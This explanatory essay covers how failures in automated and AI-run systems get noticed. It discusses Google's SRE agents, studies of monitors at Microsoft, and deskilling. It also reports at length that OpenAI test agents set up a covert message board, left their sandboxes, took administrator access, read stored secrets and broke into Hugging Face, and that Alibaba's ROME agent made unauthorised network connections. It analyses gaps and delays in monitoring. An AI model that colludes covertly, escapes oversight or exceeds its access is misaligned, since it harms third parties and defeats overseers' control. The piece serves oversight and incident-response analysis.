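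The operator needs to count failures by processor model and software version as well as by machine. API Evangelist reposted an account from a RocksDB database engineer who investigated a test that had failed twice in two months after four years without a failure. The engineer had been willing to blame the first failure on a random processor error, but the second occurred on the same type of hardware in a different data centre, and the cause turned out to be a bug in the processor. A count by machine would have shown only one failure on each.

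The third remedy is to limit automatic repairs. ByteRobust, for example, tolerates a brief network fault but removes the machine after about two alerts within five minutes. If a restart doesn't fix a run, ByteRobust removes new code and then, if that fails, runs the group replay. This works well for faults that return quickly. But if a GPU corrupts a calculation once every three weeks, the system could classify each error as temporary and restart the run, unless it keeps a record of earlier restarts.

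If a bad software update crashes every machine, a rule that removes each one after three crashes will shut down the whole service. The system should also cap how many machines it can remove, and call an engineer when many reach the crash limit together, because that points to a shared cause. When only one machine reaches the limit, the operator can replace it with a spare without stopping the run.

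### AI models that help with their own training

AI models have started to take over some of this work. Wan and colleagues mention an earlier system that used a language model to read the logs after a training failure. OpenAI's announcement *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the new coding model as "instrumental in creating itself". Researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to monitor and debug the model's training run and to track patterns during training. Early versions of the model helped with the work on later ones. After the launch, the model adjusted the number of GPUs serving users as traffic rose and fell.

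Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called headlines that "Codex built itself" an overstatement because other software companies already used AI for similar work, such as debugging and managing deployments. OpenAI also described people working with the model throughout. For instance, staff noticed when users ran into strange problems, then used Codex to find the bugs responsible. The announcement dates from February 2026, and newer models probably do more of this work with less help.

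OpenAI did not report how many faults Codex found in the training run, how many of those faults staff had found first, or whether Codex reported anything nobody had asked it to look for. An AI agent could read every log and compare every machine throughout a run, but if it sees only the loss curve and the standard alerts, it will miss the same corruption an engineer would. To catch a faulty GPU like those in Ma and colleagues' study, the agent would need permission to pause its assigned work and repeat a training step on another machine.

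## Google's AI agents for repairing its services

When a Google service fails, the engineer on call to answer alerts reads the logs, works out what is wrong and stops the damage. This is part of site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping large computer services running. Google now gives some of this work to AI agents. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes the agents and gives the volume of new code as the reason for using them. Software organisations are aiming for up to four times as many changes with AI coding assistants, and engineers cannot check and repair them all by hand. Amazon and Microsoft offer their cloud customers similar agents, called AWS DevOps Agent and Azure SRE Agent. According to Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, these agents investigate incidents and recommend or carry out repairs without a person having to start the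 process.

In this field, mitigating an incident means stopping the harm to users, whether or not anyone has found the cause. Google's engineers work from a fixed list of standard mitigations. In a walkthrough of a simulated outage, Google Cloud gives the examples of moving traffic elsewhere, returning to an earlier release, restarting and adding capacity.

### Five levels of autonomy

Papapanagiotou and colleagues define an agent's level by which parts of the work it does.

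| Level | Monitors | Investigates | Approves the repair | Carries it out | Directs a repair with several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Machine | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1 | Machine | Machine | Person | Person | Person |
| L2 | Machine | Machine | Person | Machine | Person |
| L3 | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Person |
| L4 | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

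The agent takes over investigation at L1, but a person approves every repair until L3, the same order as in IBM's 2003 levels. An engineer at L2 can therefore approve a repair without opening a log. Google displays the agent's reasoning step by step, and the engineer can comment on it or redirect the agent. But the reasoning covers only the evidence the agent examined, so an engineer who reads nothing else won't come across a fault elsewhere.

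Agents that change live systems start at L2. They move to a higher level only for specific, well-defined kinds of incident, and only after they have matched answers verified by human experts often enough to rule out luck. An L4 agent would manage a whole incident by itself, including one that no written procedure covers, and would change its plan if the first repair failed.

### From alert to repair

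The agent that responds first to an alert is called AI Operator. It works like this:

1. It starts several investigations in parallel, covering logs, the state of the live system and the other programs that the service depends on.
2. It forms hypotheses about the cause and tests them, guided by examples of how engineers investigated similar incidents.
3. It selects a mitigation.
4. For a critical operation, it waits for an engineer to accept the proposal (L2). For a minor incident, it goes ahead without approval (L3).
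5. It waits for a set time. If the alert has cleared, it stops. Otherwise it investigates again and plans another repair.
6. If it cannot find the cause, or the incident is outside its permitted limits, it calls an engineer and posts its investigation so far.

The fifth step ends the work when the alert clears, even if the cause remains. For example, moving traffic away from a faulty group of machines can be a masking repair. Human engineers do this too, because stopping the harm comes first. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that Microsoft's engineers mitigated only 7.6% of severe incidents in those services by changing code. But an engineer who has moved the traffic knows that the cause is still there and may go back to it. After an L3 repair, somebody has to read the agent's record to learn that the cause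 remains.

AI Operator cannot change the live system directly. It sends each request to a separate gateway, called Actus or the Actuation Agent, which turns the request into an exact plan and rehearses it without changing anything. The gateway also checks that the request relates to an open incident and does not conflict with another action. If the risk looks too high for an L3 repair, the gateway downgrades the request to L2 and asks an engineer to approve it. After a repair, the gateway checks whether it worked. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones or withdraw L3 permission across all of Google's systems.

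These controls limit the damage a bad repair can do, and they do not depend on the AI model's judgement. They are much less useful against a wrong diagnosis. If AI Operator blames the wrong group of machines and asks to move traffic away from it, the request relates to an open incident and may pass every check, as long as there is enough spare capacity elsewhere.

### What the time savings measure

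Google reports the following effects for tools that help a person investigate an incident. None of these figures comes from AI Operator.

| Tool | What it does | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Incident Hypothesis | Suggests one likely cause and how to check it | 10% shorter average time to mitigate |
| Investigation Dashboards | Gather the evidence about an incident on one screen | About 44% shorter average time to mitigate, for the incidents they support |
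| Anomaly detection in the dashboards | Flags unusual readings | 195% more findings |

The 10% figure is the most reliable, because Google ran a controlled comparison of incidents with and without the tool. The 44% figure applies only to supported incidents, which may be easier to diagnose. The 195% increase means nearly three times as many findings, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how many were correct or useful. They also give no success rate for AI Operator, which has run on thousands of incidents.

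None of these figures measures how long a fault goes unnoticed. Suppose a fault goes undetected for three hours, and engineers then need an hour to mitigate it. Cutting mitigation time by 44% saves about 26 minutes of the four hours that users are affected, or 11%. The saving is 44% only if an alert goes off as soon as the fault begins.

Google's tools examine far more of the system than an engineer could. AI Alert, for example, takes about two minutes to search monitoring data, logs, recent changes and maps of which services depend on which. The dashboards draw on more than 100 specialised programs that check for symptoms in parallel. An on-call engineer who opens a few screens would miss most of this, so the tools probably encounter more unrelated faults per incident than people do.

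Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not describe what happens to those unrelated faults. The dashboards first flag anomalies, then compare them with the alert and assess which are worth investigating. An engineer who noticed an unrelated anomaly might report it to the team concerned, but the design suggests that the software would discard it as noise, because it is trying to explain only one alert. If Google kept these anomalies and sent them to the right teams, the same tools could find more unrelated faults than its engineers ever found by accident.

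### How much monitors miss

Several studies of Microsoft's cloud services show how often monitors miss incidents. In *Detection Is Better Than Cure* (2023), Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues counted who or what detected incidents in 306 services during 2022. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022) covered severe incidents in one large service, which Satarin identified as Microsoft Teams in a 2023 talk on the study. Chen and colleagues compared generative AI services with other cloud services, using incidents from June 2020 to February 2024.

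| Incidents | Result |
|---|---|
| 306 services, 2022 | Monitors detected 96.7% |
| 152 severe incidents in Teams | Monitoring failed in about 36%; unclear in another 12% |
| Generative AI services, 2020–2024 | People detected 38.3% |
| Other cloud services, 2020–2024 | People detected 13.7% |

The 96.7% figure counts trivial incidents and major outages equally, and monitors raise a great many trivial incidents. In a few services, engineers investigated fewer than one in ten of the incidents raised by more than half of the monitors. The Teams study covered only severe incidents, and among these monitoring failed much more often. However, the study did not count who detected each incident and left out about 35% of incidents because their reports were incomplete.

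Generative AI services had a high figure partly because they were newer. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and for each incident that monitors reported, they had about a third as many distinct monitors as other services. Some of their failures are also hard for a conventional monitor to detect. In 14.5% of the severe incidents, the main symptom was invalid output, such as a poor answer returned without an error. People were also less likely than monitors to raise a false alarm in these services (6.6% against 11.0%).

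People find a smaller share of incidents through incidental inspection than any of these figures for human detection. Chen and colleagues count engineers and customers together, and some of the engineers were presumably looking for faults on purpose. In the 2022 data, people detected at most 3.3% of incidents. But the incidents that monitors miss can be serious. Ganatra and colleagues found that 27% of the missed or late detections they studied led to outages or affected customers.

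Newer evidence comes from a much smaller system, a personal assistant built from AI models that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) reports that over eight weeks the assistant had 22 failures that no automatic check reported at first, despite 4,286 software tests and 827 other checks. The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. The owner caught about 70% of them by reading what the assistant sent. In one case, a web error page got into the assistant's stored data, and the model turned it into a confident report about a crisis at an AI company. Wu also found that 67 of the checks had been running empty commands for months.

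The 70% is not comparable with Microsoft's figures, because Wu deliberately selected failures that the checks had missed. It shows only who noticed those failures, in one system with one operator. The follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), describes an automatic observer that now looks for every known failure pattern each day. The observer has taken over the repetitive part of the owner's checking, but it found none of the four incidents that the researchers had held back to test it, so the owner still has to look for unfamiliar failures.

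### Detectr and its dependence on complaints

Papapanagiotou and colleagues, engineers at Google, similarly write that conventional telemetry, the readings and logs that a system collects about itself, can detect only known kinds of failure, because teams tend to add alerts after something has gone wrong. Ganatra and colleagues' results support this. More than 40% of the missed detections at Microsoft had no relevant monitor, and service owners there mostly created monitors in response to earlier incidents. Software that looks for statistical anomalies doesn't fully solve the problem, because a successful product launch can look as unusual as a fault.

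Google's replacement for an engineer's noticing is to look for signs of trouble in what its users write. Detectr, which runs on Google's Gemini model, collects complaints from social media, customer support and product forums. It has four steps:

1. **Filter:** remove irrelevant posts and sort the rest into categories.
2. **Cluster:** group related complaints that may describe the same outage.
3. **De-noise:** discard groups that don't appear to describe a real problem.
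4. **Report:** write a structured report that Google can send to the responsible team.

Suppose 40 people in one city post that a video app shows a black screen after an advertisement. Every server may be responding normally, so no monitor raises an alert. Detectr could group the 40 posts, even though they word the problem differently, and send one report to the team that runs the video player.

Teams in Google Cloud, Ads, YouTube and Search use Detectr, and it has been the main way engineers learned of many outages. Papapanagiotou and colleagues credit it with reducing the impact on customers by hundreds of hours in total. They don't give the number of outages, so the saving per outage is unknown, but Detectr clearly finds real faults that monitors miss. Its observers are numerous and cost Google nothing. Like the members of the public who report pipeline leaks, they will still be there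 after Google automates its own maintenance.

Detectr can detect only faults that users notice and report, and many of the faults in earlier cases would not have reached them. The crashes in OpenAI's Rockset database, for example, had little effect on users. A failed backup affects nobody until someone needs it, and an intruder who is copying data avoids disrupting the service. Users may also believe a plausible wrong answer, such as the false report that Wu's assistant produced. If a fault affects only three customers, their reports may never form a group large enough to pass the third step. Even when Detectr works perfectly, it detects a fault only after the harm has begun, whereas an engineer who notices a disk filling up can act before any user has a reason to complain.

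### The human record behind the agents

Google's agents learned to repair services from its engineers, and Google still measures them against what engineers do. A program called IRM-Analyzer uses the chat messages, notes and typed commands from an incident to reconstruct what the engineers did and which causes they considered. When an on-call engineer declares an incident mitigated, the system suggests a description of the repair, which the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects. Human experts verify the best records, which Google calls Gold data. Every night, Google tests its agents on recent incidents. A language model grades the agents' reasoning against the Gold records, and a fixed rule counts a repair as correct only if it matches exactly, including the version of the program involved.

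Although Google does not report this, one can infer that the record of human work will shrink as agents handle more incidents. Suppose engineers handle 1,000 incidents a month, and 1% are of a certain kind. Three months of records then contain 30 examples on which to test an agent. If agents take over 90% of the incidents of every kind, the same period yields only three. An agent that gets this kind of incident right 70% of the time has a 34% chance of passing all three tests, but almost no chance of passing all 30.

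Agents will take the routine incidents first, so new human records will also increasingly describe unusual incidents that the agents couldn't handle. Old records of routine repairs may no longer describe the right repair, because Google's systems change constantly.

Google already selects a varied sample of incidents for experts to review by hand, which offers a partial remedy. Experts could also review incidents that an agent handled, so the supply of Gold data need not run out, but they would be working mainly from what the agent recorded. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI models on cloud incidents, uses engineers' reports because these contain human observations that telemetry often lacks. Google Cloud's *AI in SRE*, a companion article, lists automatic drafting of such reports among the uses of AI. Machine drafting is quicker, but the draft cannot include an odd detail that only an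 engineer noticed unless the engineer adds it.

The grading also gives agents little reason to notice unrelated faults. An agent that chooses the right repair gets the same mark for it whether or not it mentions an unrelated fault. It might get credit in its reasoning grade if the engineer in the Gold record had mentioned the same fault, but it would get none for a fault that engineers had also missed. Google could change this with little effort by giving credit for unrelated faults that the responsible team later confirmed.

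### Should engineers keep practising?

Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills artificially when manual work cannot keep up. They want engineers to design the limits on what agents may do, choose the data used to test them and govern their behaviour. They likewise argue that people who try to read every line of four to ten times as much code will tire and approve changes without reading them, so they should review designs and intentions instead.

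The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues the opposite, that people keep the skill to oversee a system by doing the work themselves, and that the system now does that work. It proposes regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot, and rules requiring overseers to show that they can override the system. Its argument is close to Bainbridge's about process operators.

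Google's position is sound for skills that nobody will need again, but its design still depends on manual skill. At L2, an engineer has to recognise a bad proposal. When AI Operator can't resolve an incident, an engineer has to take over. The Red Button is meant for catastrophic and complex outages, and pressing it can leave people to run the repair by themselves. The case for letting these skills go would be much stronger if L4 agents already handled such outages reliably.

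The most direct evidence on whether the skills fade comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through the bowel for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study covered only colonoscopies performed without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall, although the fall remained after statistical adjustment.

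Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no loss of skill among doctors in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI, and measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
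|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. Once the AI was removed, neither group performed significantly better or worse than before they had used it, after adjustment for differences between patients. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase, which makes a small change hard to detect.

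The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian result is compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a growth, and the Polish result with a fall of 11% to 47%. A fall of 11% to 24% would fit both, although the studies counted different kinds of growth. The Polish doctors were also still using AI in other procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and fade once doctors stop using AI.

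An on-call engineer's situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors, because the agents are there every day until they fail. The doctors still performed every colonoscopy themselves, whereas at L3 the engineer does none of the work, so the loss of skill could be greater at Google. But finding a growth on a screen is very different from diagnosing a server, so we can't infer much about the size of the effect in engineering from its size in medicine.

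Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested something closer to Google's work. They asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game with one of two AI tools, assigned at random. One was an agent that edited the code directly. The other was a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. Both groups then answered questions about their own code without being able to see all of it.

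| Question | With the agent | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

The second question has two choices, so the agent group did little better than guessing. This matters for incidental inspection because people need to know what was there before to notice a change. But the question is rather artificial, since the two pieces did the same thing, and a student who failed it might still have noticed a strange addition. The results on the last question support Google's view. Students with the agent predicted the effect of a change as well as the others did, and an engineer who governs a system may need that ability more than a memory of its code.

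In a second task, the students extended their games with only the chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well, but the agent group had started with better code. When Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. Seven students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time averaged 78% on comprehension, compared with 62% for six who sometimes moved on without reviewing them. Even the careful reviewers scored lower than the average student with the chatbot. The careful reviewers also knew more about programming to begin with. These groups are tiny, but the result is still a warning about L2, where the engineer's main job is approval.

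The experiment lasted about two hours and involved students, one small program and an AI model from 2025. It measured how well people understood that program, not whether they lost a skill they already had. Google already runs controlled comparisons of its SRE practices, so it could get better evidence by giving some teams regular practice without agents and comparing how quickly those teams and others resolve the incidents that agents pass to them.

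Practice in a simulator would restore only one of the things that automation removes. In the simple model of time to notice, it raises *p*, the chance that a visit reveals a fault, but not *v*, the number of visits. An engineer who trains every month on simulated outages may stay very good at diagnosis and still never look at the live system, and a simulator contains only the faults that people put into it. Giving engineers a share of the real, minor incidents would maintain both *p* and *v*, but it would be slower. If an agent needs five minutes and a person needs 30, users wait 25 minutes longer each time. That delay may be acceptable for minor incidents, which Google has already handed over completely to agents.

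## What staff noticed before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In the seven weeks before that, people and monitors at OpenAI had noticed the agents misbehaving at least three times, but the tests continued. This differs from the risk at Google, where engineers may stop looking at live systems as agents take over.

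OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the fullest account of the staff's side. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that two research firms published their own reports the same day, but OpenAI had asked them to assess the models' behavior. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI had included essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Outsiders therefore know roughly what the staff did but seldom know their reasons.

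### Observations and responses

The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to control what they could reach. They got software packages from an internal server running Artifactory. In May, agents in training runs began leaving one another notes on this server, and the notes grew into an improvised message board. By late June, its users included agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws.

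| Date | Who or what noticed | Looking for this? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission | Unknown | None on record |
| 27 June | A security monitor flagged suspicious network activity | Yes | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff dealing with a failed server found a break-in | No, they were dealing with an outage | They rebuilt the server, and tests resumed on 7 July |
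| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | Unknown | OpenAI asked whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | A security monitor flagged unusual account activity | Yes | Staff began stopping the tests the same day |
| 20 July | Staff at the two companies compared stolen credentials | No, OpenAI wanted the credentials cancelled | They connected the two investigations |

The team saw the board in May, within about two weeks of its first message on 12 May, and saw the forbidden internet access at around the time it began. OpenAI has not said what the team was doing. If its members were reading training records to see how well the model was learning, this was incidental inspection, and it came a month before the first security alert. But WIRED concluded that staff who knew of the board had apparently not told the right safety and security leaders.

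The June alert was for a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones get a response. Intruders often do this, so the alert was warranted. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym. They also recognised that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other machines. They evidently missed that agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before, and the agents kept it for another eight days.

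The responders' explanation was correct, and that may be why the alert looked harmless, because a test of hacking ability should produce activity that looks like hacking. This is a guess about their reasoning, but it fits the XZ case, where innocent explanations delayed a discovery even though the investigator was careful.

The agents' activity overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July. OpenAI gives two slightly different accounts of what happened next. In its main narrative, a monitoring alert on 5 July led responders to investigate. In its table of events, responders noticed unusual activity while recovering the server. Both could be true if the alert was about the outage. WIRED pointed out that OpenAI did not explain why the alert came only the next day.

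On either account, this is the clearest example of incidental inspection in the case. People dealing with an outage found an unauthorised account, add-ons that could run commands, and altered settings. By overloading the server, the agents had unintentionally given somebody a reason to look inside it.

The responders took the server offline, withdrew a shared password and blocked the flaw that the agents had used. A rebuilt server was running about five and a half hours after they opened a security incident. On-call staff had identified the message board nine days earlier, but according to OpenAI, its existence and significance were "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in a post that WIRED quoted, "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point".

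Agents were on the internet again shortly after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI lists no alert of its own from those days. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer.

On 19 July, the security monitor flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five hours and 34 minutes later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

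The final discovery was partly accidental. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the intrusion, and its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, said his favourite detail was that this routine request had identified the attacker.

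### Where the observations stopped

The sequence of events supports the title of IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), because escalation failed more often than noticing did. People or monitors at OpenAI observed the agents' activity four separate times between May and 19 July, and only the last observation led to a lasting stop.

The May observation apparently never reached anybody with the authority to act. In June, the people on call, who had a duty to respond, investigated but decided that it didn't need to go further. In July, the leaders learned of a break-in on a server but not that agents in separate tests were cooperating. Patching a server is a reasonable response to a security hole, but it does much less about agents that look for another hole whenever they get stuck, so the rebuild was a masking repair with respect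 to the agents' behaviour.

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes another warning, which two employees took to senior executives months before the intrusion. The executives told them that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that OpenAI could release its models on time. These employees needed a rule requiring someone to answer the warning before the tests continued. A better reporting channel would not have helped them, because they had already reached the people in charge.

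The simple model of time to notice can include this by adding *e*, the chance that a detection leads to an effective response:

mean time to an effective response = 1 / (*e*(*vp* + *m*))

If one detection in four leads to action, doubling that share halves the wait for action, just as doubling all the visits and monitoring would. Changing who receives a report usually takes much less work. The formula treats detections as independent, but good escalation would also connect them. A responder in June who knew about the forbidden internet access in May would have had a stronger case for stopping the test.

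OpenAI also missed some of what its agents did. They had administrator access to the package server for nine days before anyone found out, and OpenAI has not reported any alert from the three days they spent attacking Hugging Face. Jake Williams of the security firm Hunter Strategy, speaking to WIRED, asked why OpenAI was not already monitoring these tests if it had signs that agents were attacking the server. The discovery on 5 July was a good reason to start looking deliberately, and the tests resumed two days later.

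It is also unclear how much an earlier stop would have achieved. The tests paused in early July, and the agents found a new way out within a day of the restart. Stopping the June run would probably have prevented the intrusion only if the tests had stayed paused until somebody understood why the agents were behaving this way.

Stuckey's defence is that the investigators' theory at the time was very different from what OpenAI knows now. The important alerts are easier to pick out in hindsight, and nobody outside the company knows how many similar ones its staff correctly dismissed that month. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), a safety analysis of AI developers based on public documents, reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate-severity escalations in five months, or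 nearly seven a day. If ExploitGym alerts were as common, stopping the test for each one would have been very disruptive. OpenAI could help outsiders judge Stuckey's defence by publishing how many comparable alerts its on-call staff closed in June and what share turned out to matter.

Fear can also stop staff from reporting what they notice. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who say it was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. The dismissals came after the intrusion, so they cannot explain the silence in May. But a low threshold for reporting does little good if staff think a report could get them fired, and the dispute may give some of them that fear whichever side is right.

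Laws requiring AI developers to report what they observe to outsiders are patchy. Fortune (2026) reported on a separate case in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki. The European Commission had received an incident report, because the EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents within 15 days and the most severe within two. Fortune found no American legislation that required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, but Carlucci and colleagues note that California has a law with a 15-day reporting rule. How much outsiders learn therefore depends largely on which incidents count and who can read the reports.

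### If a machine had repaired the server

OpenAI has not said that an automated system could have handled the 4 July outage, so what follows is inference. A self-maintaining system would have detected that a package server had stopped responding. Such systems usually restart the server or replace it with a clean copy.

A restart would have kept the disk, with the unauthorised account and the add-ons still on it, so the agents would still have had access. Nobody would have had a reason to look at this evidence once the server was working again.

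Replacing the server would have removed the account, the add-ons and the message board, but a copy built from the old settings would have had the same shared password and the same flaw, so the agents could have broken in again. If the system had also wiped the old disk, investigators would have lost the most direct record of what had happened. In either case, the repair log would have shown an overloaded server and a successful recovery.

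The human responders preserved the server's storage before rebuilding. According to Willison's timeline, which he drew from a talk OpenAI gave in August, the company deleted the agents' messages at this stage. Both accounts can be true if staff cleared the live server and kept a copy. OpenAI can now date the first message to the minute, so at least some of the record survived.

But leaving evidence where agents can read it is dangerous. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server, and used it to regain administrator access. The safe approach is to copy the evidence to storage that no agent can reach, then remove it from its original location.

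A well-designed repair system might have found the intrusion on 26 June, sooner than staff did, by comparing the server's accounts, add-ons and settings with an approved list every few minutes. But many such tools restore the approved settings without alerting anyone, which would have made the break-in look like a series of small corrections. The designer could instead have the system report every unknown administrator account to a person. This would add very little work, since such accounts should be rare.

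OpenAI found that messages on the board had led other models to depart from their assigned goals. An AI repair agent that read the same messages while looking for the cause of the outage might also be influenced by them, especially if it ran on a related model. It would be safer to give the agent only the list of accounts and settings and have someone else read the messages.

### OpenAI's remedies

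OpenAI plans to monitor its models mainly by having other AI models read what they write. Many current models produce a chain of thought, a written record of their reasoning, before they act. OpenAI already monitored the chain of thought of agents that wrote code inside the company, but had paid less attention to research runs, where the problem began. It is extending the monitoring to training and testing, and aims to cover every case where a model can use tools.

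The rules for responding to an alert have changed as well:

1. A monitor flags suspicious reasoning or actions.
2. The system notifies security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes.
3. For the most serious alerts, it pages someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment.
4. If the staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

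OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

The fourth rule would have made the most difference in June, when the on-call staff decided they did not have enough reason to stop a test. Under the new rule, they would need enough reason to let it continue. They had a good explanation for the alert, so they might still have cleared it if "it comes from ExploitGym" counted as proof of a false alarm. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that require escalation whatever the explanation, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

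A new protocol will also cover misbehaviour that employees notice themselves, list the teams that must take part in a response, and specify who can pause a test or isolate a system. These changes address the failures of May and early July fairly directly. OpenAI is also adding sensors on individual machines, tripwires that no legitimate program should touch, and tools to halt all tests of one kind at once.

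OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the models' reasoning was often explicit about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident in detail. The page would also have come later than the warnings people already had, which were the June alert two weeks before the break-in and the May observation more than six weeks before. The new system would have improved on those warnings mainly because someone would have had to respond to it.

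The monitors' usefulness depends heavily on their false-alarm rate, as with the tools that search for backdoors. OpenAI has not published that rate for the extended system. If the monitors read a million agent runs a week and raised a serious false alarm on one in 10,000, staff would be paged about false alarms roughly 14 times a day.

### A firewall alert at Alibaba

Researchers at Alibaba had a similar warning earlier, while they were training an AI agent called ROME. Alibaba's cloud firewall flagged traffic from their training servers for breaking its security rules. The firewall was designed to catch intruders and misconfigured machines, not a misbehaving model.

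ROME's developers reported that they first treated the alerts as an ordinary security problem. When the alerts kept coming back, the team compared the alert times with the training records. The alerts matched periods when the agent was using its tools and running code, so the team concluded that the agent was producing the traffic.

OpenAI's responders identified the source in their first investigation but wrongly concluded that the activity could continue. Alibaba's researchers initially had the wrong source, but because they believed the problem was real, they kept investigating until they found the right one.

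Two features of Alibaba's setup helped. The firewall was outside the training system, so it gave an independent view of what the agent was doing. The people who received the alerts could also look at the training records and so connect a network event with an agent's action. If a security team had held the firewall records and a research team the training records, with no routine for comparing them, each would have had half of the explanation. OpenAI seems to have been closer to that kind of split in May, when one team knew about the message board and the incident leaders did not.

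Repeated alerts also helped the researchers discover what their model had learned to do. A self-repairing network that blocked each forbidden connection and marked the case closed could have protected other systems while leaving the researchers unaware.

### How much people still look

Carlucci and colleagues studied an imaginary but typical AI developer that uses agents to write its own software. They based the company on arrangements that Anthropic, OpenAI and others have published, so their findings describe what could go wrong under those arrangements and don't document failures at any particular firm.

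Automated monitors do most of the checking under the arrangements OpenAI and Anthropic have published. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that an AI monitor covered about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes. At Anthropic, one layer of monitors flags sessions, another filters and summarises them, and people read roughly 30 summaries a week. Employees also review code before it enters Anthropic's shared codebases, although they review research code less consistently.

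The 99.9% figure covers only coding traffic, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from research runs. Coverage can be nearly complete for one activity and almost absent for another, where an incident is more likely to go unnoticed.

Whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough depends on the problem. The delay would not have mattered for detecting the message board, which existed for two months before the intrusion. Agents moved faster during the intrusion itself. On 11 July, stolen credentials appeared on the message board 29 minutes after an agent uploaded a file to Hugging Face, so a monitor with a 30-minute delay would have reported the upload one minute after the credentials appeared.

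People who read the 30 weekly summaries have little chance of noticing something odd by accident. They see a case only if an AI monitor has flagged it, and then only in a summary written by another model, which may leave out odd details. Anthropic can presumably search far more material this way than people could ever read. The readers can check the cases that were flagged, but they learn almost nothing about those the monitors missed.

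Code review is probably the best remaining opportunity for a person to come across something unexpected, but Carlucci and colleagues see a weakness there too. The agent's explanation comes with its code, so even a careful reviewer tends to check whether the code works as described and may not ask what else it does. A company could easily test this by hiding the explanation from half of its reviewers until they had written their first comments.

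Safeguards may also weaken gradually without anybody deciding to weaken them. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each choice can be sensible, but the same pressures influence all of them, so the safeguards weaken together. If a company has four independent safeguards that each miss one problem in ten, one problem in 10,000 gets past all four. If each safeguard weakens until it misses three in ten, 81 in 10,000 get through, although no single safeguard looks dramatically worse.

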